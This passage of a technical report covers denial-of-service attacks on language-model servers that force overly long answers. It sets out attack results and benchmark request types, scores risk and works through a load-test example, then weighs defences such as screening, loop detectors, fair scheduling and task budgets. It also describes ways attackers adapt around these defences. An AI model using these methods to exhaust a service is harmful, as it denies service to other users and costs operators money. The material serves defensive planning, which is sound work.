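| Model | Mean OGF, no prefix | Mean OGF, RL-GOAL | Stall rate, no prefix | Stall rate, RL-GOAL | Mean time, no prefix | Mean time, RL-GOAL |
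|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.36 | 2.04 | 0.2% | 28.7% | 40 s | 289 s |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 9 s | 53 s |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 2.70 | 2.3% | 46.0% | 49 s | 220 s |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 49 s | 83 s |

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Pythia's mean OGF nearly doubled under attack, but its stall rate fell. A control experiment on LLaMA-2-7B shows why both are useful. When Manu and colleagues replaced the trained network with one that chose tokens at random, the mean OGF was still 0.91, but only 0.4% of answers stalled. Random text therefore accounted for about a third of the increase in mean OGF but almost none of the increase in stalls.

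EOGen's results were weaker. Its mean OGF was 1.39 on Phi-3-mini, 0.47 on LLaMA-2-7B and 0.49 on DeepSeek-Coder-7B. On DeepSeek-Coder, short random prompts had a mean OGF of 0.50, and 16.3% of the answers were at least as long as the context window, compared with 13.3% for EOGen. These figures, from Manu and colleagues' own results, contradict their claim that EOGen outperformed every simpler method on all three models.

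The OGF describes a model's failure to stop but is a poor measure of server load. Phi-3-mini's answers under RL-GOAL averaged 11,061 tokens, which gives an OGF of 2.70. An answer of the same length from a model with a million-token context window would have an OGF of about 0.01, although it could use just as much computing time. The OGF also can never reach 1 if a server limits the prompt and answer together to the context window, as vLLM does by default. Operators therefore need the length in tokens and the output cap as well as the OGF.

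Manu and colleagues conclude that their attacks are a practical way to deny service, but all their evidence comes from tests of the models themselves. They timed individual EOGen answers on an L40S GPU and did not measure delays to other users. They also note that they tested only fairly small models with short context windows.

### Plain requests under a 5,000-token cap

*BenchOverflow* measures how long answers become when a user asks for too much. It contains nine kinds of plain-text request, with more than 300 prompts of each kind. The nine kinds fall roughly into three groups by their effect on length.

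| Typical effect | What the user asks for |
|---|---|
| Answers often reach the cap | A very large stated number of words or items; text that breaks into unusually many tokens, such as emoji |
| Many very long answers, but fewer at the cap | A long public-domain text word for word; text with no end; several layers of detail for every item in a list |
| Moderately longer answers | An existing work in another format; every member of a huge category; long scenes between characters; every step of a procedure |

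The test used 100 prompts of each kind and ran each one four times on nine models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For comparison, each model also gave 400 answers to ordinary prompts from OASST2, a public collection of conversations. All answers were capped at 5,000 tokens. The main measure is the cap-saturation rate, the share of answers that reach 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 tokens.

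A threshold of 1,000 tokens means different things for different models. On ordinary prompts, Claude Sonnet averaged 310 tokens and GPT-5 averaged 1,933. According to *BenchOverflow*, ordinary prompts rarely passed any of the thresholds, but this can't be true of GPT-5. If a share *p* of its answers passed 1,000 tokens and none passed 5,000, the mean could be at most

$$1{,}000(1-p) + 5{,}000p$$

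For a mean of 1,933, *p* must be at least 23%. An alarm set at 1,000 tokens would therefore go off constantly on a service that used GPT-5, so an operator has to base its thresholds on the length of its own model's normal answers.

Refusal rates are a poor proxy for output length. Qwen3-4B refused 82% of requests that stated a very large length, but some of its refusals ran almost to the cap because the model continued with explanations or part of the task. Models also refused requests to list every member of a huge category, at rates of 45% to 93% depending on the model, and these refusals were often short.

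Most models gave answers of similar length each time they received the same prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-8B and the two LLaMA models, however, the standard deviation of answer length exceeded 1,000 tokens on a notable share of prompts. One run per prompt could easily miss the longest answers. The 5,000-token cap also lowers the mean lengths and makes models look more consistent than they are. If four answers would have run to 6,000, 9,000, 20,000 and 50,000 tokens, the test records 5,000 for each and no variation.

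Results from one model version may not apply to the next. Answer lengths correlated at about 0.7 between the two LLaMA models but at only 0.23 between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, so an operator should repeat the test after changing models. *BenchOverflow* measures neither time nor hardware use, so its results show which requests to worry about but not how many of them a server can withstand.

### Why the mean is not enough

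The mean length of answers determines how many tokens a server has to generate, but not how much memory it needs. A request's total use of the cache grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, and the average of that square is

$$E[L^2] = (\text{mean length})^2 + \text{variance}$$

The LLaMA-2-7B figures show how much variance matters. Its answers averaged 1,477 tokens without a prefix, with a standard deviation of 2,356, and 8,342 tokens under RL-GOAL, with a standard deviation of 5,608. The mean length rose 5.6-fold, while the mean squared length rose 13-fold. Even without an attack, an operator who knew only the mean length would underestimate the answers' cache use by a factor of about 3.5.

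Answers that reach the cap also take up a larger share of the server's capacity than their share of requests, because they run longer. Suppose every prompt has 300 tokens, 99% of answers also have 300, and the other 1% run to a cap of 16,384. The mean answer is only 461 tokens, but at any moment about 36% of the running requests are long ones, and they hold about 91% of the cache space in use.

The operator can also use the share of answers at the cap to see how often the cap, and not the model, ended the answer. If that share is high, raising the cap could make the load much heavier, and the operator can't tell from the recorded lengths by how much.

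### What a DREAD score leaves to judgement

Organisations that face dozens of possible threats can't run a load test for each one, so they often rate threats by judgement first. One method, DREAD, is named after its five criteria: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Assessors score a threat from 0 to 10 on each criterion and average the scores.

*Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) used DREAD to rate 50 kinds of attack on language models in schools and universities. Denial of service and denial of wallet received identical scores.

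| Criterion | Score | Meaning on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 10 | Disrupted operations, financial loss or disinformation |
| Reproducibility | 7.5 | Takes several steps but no inside knowledge |
| Exploitability | 7.5 | Takes some skill or experience |
| Affected users | 10 | Everyone with a stake in the institution |
| Discoverability | 7.5 | Takes crafted instructions or some knowledge of the system |
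| Average | 8.5 | High |

Only four of the 50 attacks scored higher. All four scored 9, which counts as critical, and were ways of manipulating what a model says or does. But 32 of the 50 attacks were rated high, so the rating does little to help an institution decide what to tackle first.

Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective and that other experts would probably choose different ones. Raising one criterion by 2.5 points, the smallest change the scale allows, would add 0.5 to the average and make denial of service critical. There is a good case for raising the scores, since a plain request of the kind in *BenchOverflow* takes one step and no inside knowledge. By the scale's definitions, it would score 10 for reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability, which would bring the average to 10.

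The high damage score is based on the assumption that the attack disrupts the institution, which the method does not test. The score would be the same for a university with one graphics card as for one with a large cloud contract. Averaging can also give a high score to an easy attack that does no harm. A threat scored 0 for damage and 10 for everything else would average 8.

Risk scores can also contain arithmetic errors. Zahid and colleagues say that ransomware's overall score would rise to 9.5 if its reproducibility score were 10. But their table gives ransomware scores of 10, 5, 5, 10 and 5, which average 7. Raising reproducibility from 5 to 10 would bring the average to 8 and leave the rating at high.

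DREAD can still help an institution list its threats and discuss them in the same terms. But using it to assess availability requires measuring how many long answers the service can handle before users notice.

### A worked assessment for one GPU

The service in this example and all its figures are invented. A small company runs a language model on one card and promises that 99% of requests will receive their first token within 2 seconds. Requests arrive at random, on average one every two seconds. The serving software reports room for 140,000 tokens in the cache. The output cap is 16,384 tokens, and each running answer grows by 25 tokens per second.

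The company first records a normal week of usage. Prompts and answers each average 300 tokens, 99% of answers stay below 1,200, and one in 5,000 reaches the cap. Staff read a sample of the longest answers to see which were useful, since some customers legitimately want long reports.

Next, they calculate the memory needed at the cap. A request with a 300-token prompt can grow to 16,684 tokens, so the cache has room for eight such requests at full length but not nine. They also estimate average use. An ordinary request runs for 12 seconds and holds about 450 tokens on average, while a long one runs for 655 seconds and holds about 8,492. If a share *p* of requests is long, the average number of tokens in the cache is

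$$M = 0.5\,\big[(1-p)\times 12 \times 450 + p \times 655 \times 8{,}492\big]$$

Average use reaches 140,000 tokens when *p* is about 4.9%. The promise will fail at a value of *p* well below that, because several long requests sometimes arrive close together by chance. If the cache is full more than 1% of the time, more than 1% of ordinary requests will arrive while it is full, and many of them will wait longer than 2 seconds.

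To check the estimate, the company copies the service to a separate machine with the same card, software and settings. It replays the recorded traffic and gradually replaces ordinary requests with ones that produce long answers, keeping the total request rate the same so that any change comes from answer length alone. The company doesn't need attack prompts for this, because a test setting can make the server ignore the end-of-sequence token until an answer reaches the chosen length.

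Several details of the test can hide the problem:

- A long answer takes almost 11 minutes, so a five-minute test would end before the cache had filled to its usual level. The company discards the first 15 minutes and measures for several hours.
- The test program has to send requests on schedule even if earlier ones are still waiting. A program that waits for each answer before it sends the next request would slow down along with the server and record too few delays.
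- Requests that fail or time out have to count as late. Leaving them out would improve the result just as the service got worse.
- One hour contains only about 1,800 requests, so the slowest 1% are about 18 requests that may all come from one bad episode. Repeating the test shows how much the result varies.

In the table, cache use and the share of time the cache is full are estimates. They assume independent arrivals and a constant speed, and approximate the fluctuations with a gamma distribution. The last two columns are invented test results for ordinary users only.

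| Share of long requests | Average cache use | Time when the cache is full | Median time to first token | P99 time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (normal week) | 2% | Almost none | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| 1% | 22% | Under 0.01% | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 2% | 42% | 0.3% | 0.2 s | 0.9 s |
| 2.5% | 52% | 1.5% | 0.3 s | 11 s |
| 3% | 61% | 5% | 0.3 s | 48 s |
| 4% | 81% | 22% | 0.4 s | 210 s |

The service meets its commitment at 2% but not at 2.5%. At 2.5%, the cache is only about half full on average and the median has barely changed, so neither figure reveals the problem. The company also checks that preemptions and a full cache coincide with the long waits. If they didn't, the cause might be computing speed or a fault in the test, and adding memory would not help.

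The limit lies between 36 and 45 long requests an hour, but only if they arrive at random. Twenty long requests sent together would fill the cache in about four and a half minutes, even though they make up only 1.1% of an hour's traffic. The company therefore needs to run a second series of tests with bursts and record the smallest burst that breaks the promise, as well as the highest steady rate.

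### Adding likelihood and cost

The load test gives the severity of an attack. To turn it into a risk, the company also has to estimate how often someone will try, how often they will succeed and what each failure costs. A simple formula for the expected loss per year is

$$R = F \times v \times (Hc + K)$$

*F* is the number of attempts per year, and *v* is the chance that an attempt pushes the service past its limit. *H* is the number of hours the failure lasts, *c* is the cost per hour in refunds and lost sales, and *K* covers other costs, such as staff time and emergency hardware. If a company pays another provider by the token, *K* also includes the extra usage bill.

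Suppose the company expects two attempts a year and gives each a 50% chance of success. A failure lasts three hours at $400 an hour and costs another $1,500 to deal with. The expected loss is then

$$2 \times 0.5 \times (3 \times 400 + 1{,}500) = \$2{,}700 \text{ per year}$$

The company can base *v* on how often a request makes its model run to the cap in prompt benchmarks, how many such answers the load test shows the server can handle, and whether the account settings let one customer request that many. It can take *H* and *c* from earlier outages and its contracts.

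*F* is much harder to estimate, because the public record contains no confirmed outage caused by deliberately provoked long answers. If attempts could occur anywhere from once in ten years to ten times a year, the expected loss ranges from $135 to $13,500. Reporting that range is more honest than multiplying precise measurements by a guess to get a single figure.

The company can also calculate how many attempts a year would justify the cost of a protective measure. Each attempt costs it $1,350 on average, so a measure that costs $5,400 a year and stops every attempt would pay for itself only if there were at least four attempts a year. The managers may find it easier to judge whether four is plausible than to choose an exact value for *F*.

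Accidental excess needs a separate estimate, which the company can base on its own data. In a normal week, one answer in 5,000 reaches the cap, or about nine a day. The service can handle at least 36 an hour if they arrive at random, so scattered accidents are no threat. A faulty update that made 3% of all answers run to the cap would be a threat, and the company can estimate the likelihood of one from its history of faulty updates.

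An expected loss can also understate how severe a rare event would be. A 1% yearly chance of losing $200,000 has an expected cost of $2,000, less than that of the attacks in the example, but losing $200,000 could close a small company. The assessment should therefore state the largest loss from a single event next to the expected yearly loss.

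## Which defences keep the service available, and what do they cost?

An operator can limit what each customer asks for, stop answers that run on too long, or divide the hardware so that one customer's long answers delay others less. All of these measures inconvenience legitimate users, through effects such as rejected requests, shortened answers or longer waits for big jobs. There is also little evidence for them. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that most methods for shortening output are designed to save money in ordinary use, and only a few address deliberate attempts to waste resources.

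### Limits counted in tokens

An operator can limit customers by tokens rather than requests, giving each one an allowance that refills at a steady rate. Because an answer's length isn't known in advance, the server can deduct the maximum output length when the request starts and return the unused tokens at the end. If it deducts tokens only after each answer, a customer can start many long answers before the limit takes effect.

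Suppose each customer may use 10,000 output tokens per minute. That allows 50 ordinary answers, while ten 32,768-token answers a minute would need 33 times the allowance. But a single answer running at 25 tokens per second uses only 1,500 tokens per minute, so a customer could run six long answers at once without exceeding the limit. At full length, those six answers would need about 197,000 tokens of cache, more than the 180,000 in the earlier one-card example.

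The operator therefore also needs to limit how much each customer runs at once. With a limit of two simultaneous requests and a cap of 8,192 tokens, one customer's answers can fill at most 9% of that cache. The request limit also restricts a customer who sends 20 short questions together, even though those questions would need less memory than two long answers. Limiting each customer's share of the cache instead avoids that problem but can leave memory unused when few customers are active.

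Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, measured how much strict request limits reduce throughput. They replayed ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and treated each of its 27 models as a customer. A limit of five requests per minute kept waiting times similar for all customers, but the server processed only 340 tokens per second, compared with 779 under the fair scheduler described below. Raising the limit to 30 increased throughput to 747 tokens per second but let the busiest customers delay everyone else again.

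Any per-customer limit also fails if the attacker can open enough accounts. In the example with two requests and a cap of 8,192 tokens, 11 accounts could fill the cache.

### Screening prompts

The screening method that needs the least computation measures perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. It works well on calculated prompts, which look like nonsense. Using Llama 3.1 8B, *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average perplexity of 14.6 for ordinary prompts and 5,104 for one kind of calculated prompt. But the fluent prompts of AutoDoS scored only 3.4, so a filter that rejects high-perplexity text would block ordinary prompts before it blocked these.

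Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, combine three checks:

1. The system compares the prompt's meaning with a database of known attacks, which starts with 15 examples of each type.
2. It searches for exact fragments of known attacks, which can reveal a short harmful phrase inside a long harmless text.
3. A separate language model judges the prompts that are left.

If an attack gets through and causes excessive output, the system tests parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the model to find the part responsible, then stores that part. For a new type of attack, it also rewrites the judge's instructions.

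The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Language-model judge alone | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS (calculated prompts) | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD's main advantage is on fluent attacks. Sivaroopan and colleagues say it always scores highest, but the perplexity filter did slightly better on EOGen.

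The three checks take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. A legitimate prompt must pass all three, which delays the first token by almost 1.8 seconds. As the database grows, the system can reject known attacks sooner, but ordinary users still wait for the judge. An operator could let the main model start generating an answer during the judge's check and cancel it if the judge rejects the prompt, though this would waste some computation.

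The first example of a new attack may still reach the model, because the system learns from attacks it failed to stop. The search looks for exact matches, so a small change to a known fragment evades it. Attackers could also target the judge, like the agent guardrails discussed earlier, so Sivaroopan and colleagues recommend a tight limit on its output. They say defending such judges against attackers who adapt is an open problem.

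### Output caps and reasoning budgets

Even a fairly low output cap would not affect most ordinary chats. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 99.7% of responses in ShareGPT, the collection of real chats, were shorter than 2,000 tokens. Lowering a cap from 32,768 to 2,000 tokens makes the longest possible answer about 16 times shorter and, ignoring the prompt, cuts its total cache use about 270-fold.

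Output caps disrupt ordinary use of reasoning models much more than that of other models. GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens on ordinary prompts in *BenchOverflow*, so a 2,000-token cap would probably cut off many of its answers. Caps also don't help when a server is too slow for even moderately long answers, as the ThinkTrap tests showed. An operator can set a different cap for each task, such as 10 tokens for a yes-or-no decision and 16,000 for a report, but should give the highest cap only to customers who need it.

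If a single cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, a model may use all its tokens on reasoning and never reach an answer. A reasoning budget limits the reasoning separately. For example, the software could end the reasoning after 3,072 tokens and leave 1,024 for the answer. The user then gets a reply, though it may be wrong if the problem needed more reasoning.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes several more flexible methods. Some train the model to stay within a budget, some stop the reasoning once the model's predictions are certain enough, and others set the budget by the difficulty of the question. These methods save tokens in normal use, but an attacker may be able to exploit their rules. Chatter Attack keeps a model's predictions uncertain, and a budget based on difficulty gives more tokens to a question that only looks hard. A fixed limit enforced by the software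 is cruder but doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

The little evidence from tests under attack supports this caution. *PD3F* tested two length-control methods, one of which adjusted the model's effort to the difficulty of the question. Neither worked consistently, and both failed against a model that an attacker had trained to write long answers.

### Stopping loops

A loop detector can end a bad answer long before it reaches the cap. RecurrentDetector, which Yu and colleagues developed, looks at the model's internal activity instead of its wording. For each pair of tokens *i* and *j*, it calculates

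$$S_{ij} = \frac{\text{neurons in the same on-or-off state at both tokens}}{\text{all neurons compared}}$$

One defence detects loops by comparing the model's internal state at each token with its states elsewhere in the answer. The similarity to the closest match averages around 0.85 in ordinary text and rises above 0.95 in a loop, because the model repeats its earlier states. After 400 tokens, a small classifier uses these values to decide whether to stop generation. Each decision takes 0.36 milliseconds, much less time than generating a token.

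| Model | Loops caught | Ordinary answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6% | 1.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 100% | 2.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 97.1% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0% | 0% |

The detector missed half the loops on Llama 2 13B. Its accuracy on that model was still 95.2%, the same as its average accuracy, because most of the test answers were ordinary.

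False alarms matter more on a real service, where loops are rare. Suppose a service produces 10,000 ordinary answers and 10 loops. In ShareGPT, about 22% of responses are longer than 400 tokens, so the detector would check about 2,200 ordinary answers. At the average error rate of 2.6%, it would wrongly stop about 57 of them and catch about 8 loops, so about seven out of eight interrupted answers would be legitimate. There could be more false alarms if the detector repeats its check after every token, because a long answer then has many chances to trigger one.

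An operator can reduce the harm from these errors by pausing a suspicious answer and asking the user whether to continue. This doesn't help an automated program with no user to ask. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, so a company that buys answers from a larger provider can't use it.

Yu and colleagues tested the detector on loops that their own search produced, mostly from short strings of random tokens. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about it, or on a reasoning model that keeps repeating its reasoning. Their search also found loops despite the models' default repetition penalties, which make recently used tokens less likely.

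### Sharing the server by tokens served

A scheduler can limit the harm without deciding which answers are suspicious. Sheng and colleagues keep a counter for each customer, which measures the service received as

$$W = n_{\text{in}} + 2n_{\text{out}}$$

Here *n*ᵢₙ and *n*ₒᵤₜ are the numbers of input and output tokens. Output tokens count double because they take more resources to produce. When there is room for another request, the scheduler takes the oldest one from the customer with the lowest counter. If a customer returns after a break, the scheduler raises their counter to at least the lowest value among waiting customers, so nobody can save up unused service and claim it all at once.

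Suppose a server handles one request at a time and writes 100 tokens per second. Customer A sends four requests that each produce a 6,000-token answer. Just afterwards, customers B and C each send three requests that each produce a 200-token answer. We count only the answer tokens to keep the numbers simple.

| Customer | Answers finish, first come, first served | Answers finish, fair sharing |
|---|---|---|
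| A | 60, 120, 180 and 240 s | 60, 132, 192 and 252 s |
| B | 242, 244 and 246 s | 62, 66 and 70 s |
| C | 248, 250 and 252 s | 64, 68 and 72 s |

Fair sharing cuts the average time for B and C from 247 seconds to 67, while A's last answer arrives only 12 seconds later. The server does the same amount of work either way. B and C still wait a minute for A's first answer because the scheduler doesn't interrupt running requests.

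If A sent the four requests from four accounts, every waiting account would have a counter of zero when the first answer ended. If the scheduler broke ties by arrival time, B and C would again wait four minutes.

When the scheduler was tested with Llama 2 7B on a 24 GB graphics card, one customer's waiting time stayed roughly constant while another sent more and more requests. Every answer in that test was 256 tokens long, so it showed that the scheduler protects against too many requests, but didn't test whether it protects against answers of 30,000 tokens. Adding the scheduler to existing software took about 100 lines of code.

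The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. For two customers who always have requests waiting, the difference in service is at most

$$2\max(L_{\text{input}},\ 2M)$$

where *L*ᵢₙₚᵤₜ is the longest prompt in tokens and *M* is the number of tokens that fit in the cache. The difference doesn't grow over time, but with room for 180,000 tokens it could reach 720,000 units, or 360,000 output tokens. Sheng and colleagues also derive a limit on how long a customer with no other requests in progress can wait. For ten customers and a server that always produces at least 1,000 output tokens per second, that limit would be 54 minutes. Real waits should usually be much shorter, but fair sharing alone can't guarantee a quick response.

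Fair sharing doesn't prevent head-of-line blocking either, because the scheduler admits no other request when the chosen one doesn't fit in memory. Sheng and colleagues left the interruption of running requests to future work.

They also tried to predict each answer's length from the customer's last five answers, which slightly reduced the differences in service. An attacker could mislead this predictor by sending five requests that produce short answers before one that produces a long answer. *Equinox* (2025) argues that token counts alone do not adequately measure fairness, and proposes separate counters for users' experience and their resource use.

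### Keeping room for short requests

An operator can reserve part of the memory for short requests so that long answers never fill all of it. For example, a server with room for 180,000 tokens could set aside 120,000 for requests of up to 1,500 tokens and 60,000 for longer ones. Since nobody knows in advance which answers will be long, every request starts in the short section. If it passes 1,500 tokens, it needs a place in the long section, which can hold three requests of 16,384 tokens.

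When the long section is full, the server pauses the request and frees its memory. Pausing at 1,500 tokens adds little computation, because the server can later recalculate that much text in a single step if it processes 2,048 tokens at a time. An attacker can still occupy the three long places, but enough memory remains for 80 short requests at full length. Legitimate long jobs may have to wait, and some memory goes unused when there are none.

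Admission control also limits the queue. Suppose a server produces 1,400 tokens per second and its operator wants nobody to wait more than 30 seconds. The server can accept 42,000 tokens of waiting work, or 140 answers at an expected 300 tokens each. If all 140 ran to a 4,096-token cap, the queue would take almost seven minutes to clear. Assuming the maximum length for every request is safer, but it would limit the queue to ten requests. Rejecting a request quickly is better than accepting it and letting it time out, as long as the user's software doesn't retry at once.

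The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites a queue-based design that kept throughput steadier under heavy load. Heavy load differs from an attack, so an operator should test any division of memory with deliberately long answers before relying on it.

### PD3F

PD3F combines scheduling with a method for ending answers early. Several members of its team also developed AutoDoS, one of the three attacks they tested it against.

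After each request, the system records the running time *T*, peak memory *M*, peak processor use *G*, and the lengths of the prompt and answer, *L*ᵢₙ and *L*ₒᵤₜ. It uses these to calculate a Resource Index with two parts. The consumption index compares the request with the average for ordinary ones:

$$I_c = \frac{\sqrt{T^2 + G^2 + L_{\text{out}}^2}}{\sqrt{\bar{T}^2 + \bar{G}^2 + \bar{L}_{\text{out}}^2}}$$

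The bars mark the averages for ordinary requests. The tendency index measures whether a request's time, memory, prompt length and answer length are in similar proportion to those of an ordinary request. The system sets the normal range of each index from how much its values varied across past harmless requests.

The formula for the consumption index appears to use unscaled values. If so, the index depends mostly on answer length. Suppose an ordinary request takes 10 seconds at 100% processor use and produces 300 tokens, while a long one takes 130 seconds and produces 4,096. The index is about 13, close to the ratio of the two lengths, and a useful report of 4,096 tokens would score the same.

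Each user has a separate queue and a reputation score, and the server handles users with the highest scores first. Ordinary requests raise the score. If both parts of the index look abnormal, the score falls by an amount proportional to *I*c. Users who have waited a long time gradually recover their original score.

The reputation score *S* also sets the length at which the system starts to end an answer:

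$$L_u = L_{\min} + \frac{S}{S_{\text{initial}}}(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

*L*ₘₐₓ is the output cap, and *L*ₘᵢₙ is twice the average length of ordinary answers. If these are 4,096 and 600, a user whose score has halved can receive 2,348 tokens before the system intervenes. It then makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, with a stronger push as the answer gets longer or repeats itself. The answer usually ends close to the chosen length without an external cut-off.

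A new user starts with the full score, so *L*ᵤ equals the cap and the first attack can run to its full length. An attacker with many new accounts could repeat this. Sivaroopan and colleagues make a similar criticism and add that catching one user doesn't stop others from sending the same prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 10 ordinary users, a 4,096-token cap and one request running at a time. They report that, under attack, their defence gave ordinary users more than four times the throughput of first come, first served in most cases, and more than twice that of round robin, which serves users in turn. The largest improvement was almost 500%. The table shows requests completed per second, including attackers' requests during an attack.

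| Model | Attack: first come | Attack: round robin | Attack: PD3F | No attack: first come | No attack: round robin | No attack: PD3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.64 | 7.27 | 9.59 | 8.54 |
| Llama 70B | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.60 | 6.80 | 6.14 | 6.45 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.66 | 5.64 | 5.84 | 6.22 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.51 | 3.45 | 3.74 | 4.16 |
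| Qwen 72B | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

PD3F helped every model during attacks. When there was no attack, it reduced Llama 70B's throughput by 40% compared with first come, first served, although Zhang and colleagues describe the methods as comparable. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, because round robin was 32% faster than first come, first served on Llama 8B, and changing the order of requests shouldn't change the total work when they run one at a time.

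PD3F also doesn't restore normal service. With PD3F protecting Llama 8B, ordinary users completed 1.71 requests per second under AutoDoS, about a fifth of the rate without an attack. Both parts of the defence contributed. Replacing the scheduler with round robin cut the rate to 0.82. Removing the strengthened ending on Llama 70B made the total processing time under AutoDoS 3.6 times as long.

The effect on answer quality is hard to judge. Across three sets of 100 questions each, average accuracy rose from 62% to 72% for Llama 8B but fell by four percentage points for both Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. These samples are too small to rule out a modest loss.

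The throughput gains also come from tests on a server that runs one request at a time, which is unusually easy to block. PD3F would probably improve throughput less on a server that uses continuous batching.

### When a long answer is legitimate

A long proof and a pointless chain of reasoning can use the same time, memory and number of tokens. They can also look alike to another language model; one used as a judge missed up to 65.6% of Chatter Attack responses. Measuring the harm from false alarms therefore requires testing harmless requests with very long answers, but the published tests contain few or none.

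| Defence | Reported false alarms | Harmless requests in the test | Attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD | None at the chosen similarity threshold, in a set of 100 prompts | School mathematics, common sense, general knowledge, code and science questions | Left open |
| RecurrentDetector | 2.6% of ordinary answers, up to 5.2% on one model | ShareGPT chats and failed attack prompts | Not tested |
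| PD3F | 0.8–1.3% of alarms on average, up to 6.6% on one model | The same kinds of question as for SHIELD | Not tested |

SHIELD's result covers only the first of its three checks. Even if all 100 prompts had been harmless, a check that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still make no errors in about 5% of such tests.

PD3F's false-alarm figure is not comparable with RecurrentDetector's because Zhang and colleagues divide false alarms by all alarms. Their result therefore depends on how many attacks the test contains, and if attacks were rarer on a real service, a larger share of the alarms would be false. They also note that their experiments included no harmless requests for long text. PD3F's near-perfect detection therefore shows only that it can separate short exercises from long attacks, which is much easier than telling a legitimate long report from an attack.

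Attackers can adapt by staying just below a defence's threshold, but this can reduce the damage they do. Suppose a defence reacts to answers over 1,000 tokens. An attacker could request 328 answers of 1,000 tokens instead of ten answers of 32,768. The server would still generate about the same number of tokens, but total cache use would be about 33 times lower. The attacker would also have to send many more requests, so ordinary request limits would become useful again.

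It is therefore safer to use detection to set priorities than to block users. A wrong decision then slows a legitimate job instead of cancelling it.

### Budgets for whole tasks

An output cap doesn't limit the number of steps an agent takes, so the agent also needs a budget for the whole task. This budget counts input tokens, output tokens, tool calls, money and elapsed time from the user's request to the final answer. If the agent starts other agents, they should share this budget, since otherwise each new agent could raise the task's total limit.

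In the ToolBench tests in *Beyond Max Tokens*, a budget of 10,000 output tokens would have left plenty of room for the average normal task and stopped attacked tasks at about 12% to 16% of the length they usually reached. The user whose task was attacked would still not get an answer, but other people's requests would suffer much less.

A budget for output alone would have missed the attacked Gemini request in the OpenClaw tests, because almost all of its tokens were input.

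Legitimate research or programming can take hundreds of steps, so a single limit for all tasks would be too strict for some or too generous for others. When an agent reaches its limit, it can save its work and request an extension. The request should state what the agent has completed and used, and the agent shouldn't be able to approve it. Zhang and colleagues found that defences designed for autonomous agents remain largely unexplored, so these budgets are based more on arithmetic than on tests.

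### A set of measures for a small provider

The one-card company from the earlier risk assessment can hold 140,000 tokens in its cache and caps output at 16,384 tokens. It could start with the settings below, then repeat its load test.

| Measure | Starting value | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Default output cap | 2,048 tokens, with 16,384 on request | Fewer than 1% of answers need the higher cap |
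| Places for long answers | One per customer, four in total | Several long reports have to wait their turn |
| Other simultaneous requests | Eight per customer | Large batches take longer |
| Fair sharing by tokens | Output counts double | Heavy users wait longer at busy times |
| Queue limit | Reject new requests if the expected wait exceeds 30 seconds | Some users have to try again later |
| Daily token allowance | Five times the customer's normal use | Sudden growth needs approval |

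With 300-token prompts, four long answers at full length would use 66,736 tokens, just under half the cache. The rest could hold 31 other requests at the default cap, while normal traffic needs only about 6 places at a time. An attacker would need at least four accounts to fill all 31 places. Even then, at 25 tokens per second per answer, a place would become free every 2.6 seconds on average, and fair sharing would give it to a customer who had used less. Under the old cap, eight answers could fill the whole cache, and a place would become free only every 82 seconds.

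The company can start by running a loop detector that only raises alarms, and let it stop answers once staff have checked those alarms against real traffic. SHIELD's judge is harder to justify because it would take up 1.6 of the 2 seconds the company promises for the first token.

A reseller can't change its supplier's scheduler, but it can set output caps, token allowances and limits on simultaneous requests for each customer, and give free users a separate quota. It also needs a spending limit that blocks further calls, because an email alert won't stop an attack when no one is there to act on it.

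### A set of measures for an edge device

On a phone, the limits should reflect what the owner notices. The starting values below are based on the iPhone's settled speed and battery use in the earlier tests:

- One minute per answer, or about 1,400 tokens, after which the phone shows the text so far and offers to continue.
- 1% of the battery per task, which allows about 3,300 tokens in a little over two minutes.
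- Five model calls and four minutes for a whole task, including time spent reading prompts and using tools.
- A context of 4,096 tokens, which would limit the cache for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to about 118 MB.
- A daily battery allowance for background tasks, which should also pause when the phone is hot.

Each device needs its own values. The Samsung phone, for example, processed prompts so slowly that only one or two calls would fit in a four-minute task.

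A robot's output cap should follow from its deadline. If it has to act within *D* seconds, its other software needs *T*ₒₜₕₑᵣ, reading the prompt takes *T*ₚᵣₑ and each token takes *τ*, then the longest safe answer is

$$L = \frac{D - T_{\text{other}} - T_{\text{pre}}}{\tau}$$

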